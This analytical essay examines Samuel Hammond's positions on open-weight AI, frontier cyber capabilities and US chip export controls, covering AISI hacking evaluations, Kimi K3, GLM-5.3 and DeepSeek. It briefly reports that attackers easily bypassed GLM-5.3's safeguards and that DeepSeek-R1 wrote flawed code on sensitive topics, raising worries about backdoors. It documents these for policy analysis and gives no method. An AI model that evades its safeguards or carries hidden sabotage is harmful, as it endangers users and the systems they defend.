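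Moonshot came closer to what Hammond had in mind, though after his deadline. In October 2026 it said it aimed not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company had removed hacking-related material from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test. A version without the filtering scored 90.5%.

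This is a real but limited concession from a leading open-weight developer. Moonshot promised only that it would not go beyond the best existing models, so it can still release models with hacking abilities that closed models already have. Even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro did better on the test than the model it replaced. Moonshot may also have had its own government in mind, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

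Other developers have shown less restraint. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues found that attackers could usually get past its safeguards with simple techniques. Anthropic has a commercial interest in criticising an open competitor, but AISI and CAISI had reported a similar weakness in Kimi K3. Hammond was right about the models, but Mowshowitz was closer to right in doubting the advocates. Many advocates now accept that open weights carry special risks, but few have said which models they would keep closed.

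### How long defenders had

The following example is not Hammond's own. "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated company networks, has about 20 computers. An attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Within a short time, two companies had closed models that could take over the network.

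Adding AISI's gap of four to seven months to April gives a date between August and November. But the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished the network in July, succeeding in one of ten attempts. By that measure, defenders had about three months.

But K3 still trailed the best American models, reaching step 17 on average while they reached step 28.5. The two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

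A model that succeeds once in ten attempts can still be useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give 90%. Repeated attempts are cheap, since AISI put the cost of a full attempt with GLM-5.2 at about $46. But a real company might notice the early failures and shut the attacker out, whereas The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. One success in ten is also weak evidence of K3's true success rate, which could easily be 2% or 30%.

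GLM-5.3 is more likely to have caught up. Fasano and colleagues wrote in late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that models as capable of cyberattacks "have now arrived". Other tests make GLM-5.3 look weaker. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). And if Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. So defenders had between three and five months before open models became a serious threat of this kind, and perhaps longer before one fully matched Mythos Preview.

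Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used some of that time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But users aren't protected until they install the fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before the fixes reached users. In such cases, how quickly updates reach users matters more than how many months behind open models are.

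By December, OpenAI's newest closed models had beaten the hardest network AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. If open models stay as close to closed ones as they have been, one could reach that level in 2027. But AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models can repeat the large jumps closed models have made since April.

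### The case for openness at the frontier

The best argument for releasing even frontier weights starts from Hammond's own emphasis on adaptation. Anthropic chose which defenders got Mythos Preview early, and a small hospital or water company was unlikely to be among them. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. If attackers will get these abilities within months anyway, it seems unfair to make most defenders wait as long.

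Hammond can answer part of this. The hospital doesn't need the model if the companies that make its software have it, find the flaws first and send out fixes, so a head start for those companies can protect many organisations that never use the model. This works badly for the neglected systems Moonshot mentions, because their users may be the only people left to fix them.

Openness also helps research. AISI says that some safety work, including work by its own staff, requires access to a model's weights. Much of this work can probably use open models that are a few months old. But researchers studying a danger that only the newest models pose would need special access from the developer, and Hammond's tests and disclosures do not guarantee that access to anyone outside government.

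His reply is weakest on the concentration of power. In 2023 he called open models an essential check on the state and a handful of large companies, but that check comes late if the most capable models always stay closed. The delay hardly matters for ordinary work, since an unhappy customer can switch to an open model that is nearly as good. It matters much more in hacking, where a company or government with a few months' lead might break into systems that nobody else can yet defend. Reporting to the government would help against a reckless company, but not against a government that wanted to use the lead itself.

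## Open models, chips and competition with China

The United States cannot keep Chinese model weights from crossing borders, but it can restrict who gets the chips needed to train and run models, and Hammond wants it to do so more strictly. The files for Moonshot's Kimi K3 come to 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and anyone with a gigabit connection can download them in about three and a half hours. But a user needs at least a dozen Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights, and Moonshot needed far more computing power to train the model.

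Chip controls fit his theses on open source. He thinks it is pointless to restrict a capability that is already everywhere, and chip controls take effect before a model exists. Like his $100 million threshold, they depend on the most capable models needing a lot of computation, which a government can measure. A shortage of chips also constrains Chinese companies, which American testing rules don't bind. But the controls can hold back the harmless open models that Hammond would leave alone, because a company short of chips has to ration them among all its projects.

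### DeepSeek and the value of more chips

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some commentators took its low training cost as proof that export controls were futile. Hammond's institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). The post names no author, so it shows the institute's view but not necessarily Hammond's.

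Part of the argument is that the controls take time to work. They took full effect only in October 2023, and until then China could import the H800 chips that DeepSeek used. The rules then barred chips above roughly the level of Nvidia's H100, and a new generation of chips takes two to three years to reach customers, so the limit excludes little at first and more every year. If each generation were twice as fast as the last, a buyer held at the limit would have chips half as fast as the best after one generation and a quarter as fast after two. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also blamed gaps in the rules, including smuggling and slow updates that gave Chinese companies time to stockpile.

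The institute also argued that efficiency makes chips more valuable. It reasoned that large oil reserves would have been worth more if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times farther on the same petrol. If an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both adopt a technique that doubles what each chip can do, the American company still has ten times the computing power. DeepSeek's techniques could narrow the gap only until its rivals copied them, and DeepSeek had published many of them.

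But a ratio matters less when the worry is a fixed level of danger. If a model needs a certain amount of computation to become good at hacking, an efficiency gain lets the poorer company reach that level too. The institute largely accepted this. It estimated that the cost of training a model on the scale of GPT-4 had already fallen tenfold, expected models of that generation to spread "by default", and thought attempts to license their release would probably fail. It recommended preparing defences instead, much as Hammond had in 2024. On this view, export controls protect a lead at the frontier but do little to stop older abilities from spreading.

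The post estimated that algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would need about 3.3 doublings, or one and a half to four years, to reach where the rival had been if its own stock of chips never grew. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found a gap of about this size in spending, with Anthropic having spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet the best Chinese open models trail by months, so their developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways, such as buying more chips, renting American ones abroad or copying American models.

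The value of a lead of months depends on the institute's other claim, that AI would probably reach an "inflection point" beyond human level between 2025 and 2027. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, from July 2026, explains how a short lead in those years could become permanent. OpenAI planned to run an automated AI researcher on about eight times as much effective computation as DeepSeek has in total. If each such system speeds up work on the next, the company that starts first keeps extending its lead. If research doesn't accelerate like that, export controls only delay China's progress. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports them for this more modest purpose, to "slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts but not stop them.

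### Hammond on Nvidia's H20

Hammond made a similar case under his own name on April 8, 2025, in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025). He called hardware America's only structural edge in AI and argued that the United States could not let Nvidia's H20 chips into China. He warned that the Commerce Department was too busy with tariffs to block $16 billion of orders for the chips.

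Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 limits. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the researcher Lennart Heim explains that the company gave it the best memory available because the rules did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data. A model writes text one small piece at a time, and the chips must read a large share of its weights from memory for each piece. A chip with fast memory can therefore be good at running models even if mediocre at training them. This matters most for reasoning models like R1, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

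Hammond was more interested in how DeepSeek was organised than in its test scores. A hedge fund manager, Liang Wenfeng, ran it as a side project, which is unusual in China. Hammond thought the government might spoil it by adopting it as a national champion. He also pointed out that Liang called hardware the main bottleneck.

Hammond also said in the interview that China had added 446 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year, a rise of about 20%, while the United States had seen no net increase. This complicates the case for chip controls, because a country with plenty of power can partly make up for having older chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

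Washington did block the H20 later that spring, but reversed itself after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, as Phenomenal World (2025) recounts. In January 2026 the administration also permitted exports of the more powerful H200, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 was "not permitted", and the government later let only a handful of companies import some, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. China evidently wants its own chip industry enough to turn down some American chips, so relaxing the controls would not necessarily keep it dependent on Nvidia, as Huang had argued it would.

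### Kimi K3 and the ban that Washington dropped

In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web design code, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Within days, the Trump administration was again debating a ban on advanced Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in 2025, but officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked them. Some of those officials had since left.

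Most of the American industry opposed a ban. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the administration that they relied on Chinese models because they could not afford the leading closed ones, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he did not support a ban either, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that Anthropic did not sign the industry's open letter, but its chief executive wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Politico reported that the Commerce Department would not act soon, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026). By September, Mozilla had written that Washington had decided against a ban.

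Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that a ban would have failed because nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded. Hammond's theses on futility support the same conclusion. This argument is weaker for a model as large as K3, because few people own a dozen data-centre chips. Most users would reach the model through a hosting company, which a government can regulate. An earlier proposal that Axios describes would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

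Hammond's clearest statement on K3 is a letter to House Republican leaders that he signed on August 27 with officials of two conservative groups, American Compass and Heritage Action. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) reproduces it. Citing recent reports, the signers wrote that China had trained K3 on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, at least partly in China. They asked Congress to add three bills to the annual defence act. One would write existing limits on chip sales into law, another would require location verification for advanced chips, and the third would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

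The letter does not mention a ban on Chinese models, so it does not show where Hammond stood in the July debate. It also does not mention distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called stealing. The letter is consistent with Hammond's 2024 theses and applies their focus on the most capable models to foreign developers.

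His institute had proposed a different answer to Chinese open models, "open source diplomacy", in its DeepSeek post. It expected governments to prefer open models because they can control them, but worried that a hostile developer could hide backdoors in the weights. So it wanted American companies to lead in open models too, with government testers auditing the models and their training data. There is some evidence for the worry. Just Security reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics that Beijing considers sensitive. This may not be sabotage, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could have side effects on its code.

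### Did the controls produce the open models?

Critics of the export controls think the controls helped create the competition they were meant to prevent. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity forced Chinese companies to find efficient training methods, and that China will have both the methods and the chips once it can make advanced chips itself. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers had turned to engineering to make up for their more limited computing power. For example, many use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of a model's weights are active for each piece of text.

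Scarcity may also explain why these companies publish their weights. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can let other people run the model on their own chips. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* calls this turning a computing disadvantage into a distribution advantage. Transformer reports that Moonshot, for example, had to pause new subscriptions to K3 because it was running out of chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese developers increased their activity on open-source language model projects substantially more than American developers did, and concluded that American containment policies may have accelerated open innovation. Their comparison is suggestive, but Beijing was also promoting open source, and the two causes are hard to separate.

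If the critics are right, the policy leads Chinese companies to publish more open models, which has benefits Hammond should welcome because he values most open models. But it also encourages some of the world's strongest developers to publish their best models, which is the kind of release he worries about.

The claim about efficiency is less convincing than the one about openness. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that some of DeepSeek's methods came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, which had long worked on getting more out of its computers. American companies also want efficient models, since they have to pay for chips. Scarcity probably strengthened the incentive, but a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to save computing power.

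Liang's account supports the case for the controls. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, he said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could offer him only 16,000, or 8%. Huawei expected to make 750,000 in the whole year for all Chinese AI companies combined. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now. He may have exaggerated the shortage to explain delays to his investors, but he had little reason to make American policy look effective in private.

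One way around the shortage is to use American chips abroad. Transformer cites the White House adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that Moonshot almost certainly trained K3 on Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. In January 2025, Hammond's institute called for a law against such remote access, the Remote Access Security Act. Congress was still considering it in July 2026.

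Chip supply clearly limits Chinese developers, but that does not show that the controls will keep working. K3 is a poor test of the controls. If its developer used smuggled or rented Blackwell chips, supporters can blame weak enforcement, and critics can say that enforcement will always be weak. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be much stronger evidence against Hammond's position. Zhipu AI has already built a one-gigawatt data centre using only domestic chips, according to Transformer.

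China may also choose to stop publishing its best models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that the most powerful ones will not remain freely downloadable, and by July Beijing was reportedly considering tighter export controls on models and weights. American startups could then lose access to new Chinese models even without a ban from Washington, and they would need the American open models that Hammond's institute asked for in 2025.
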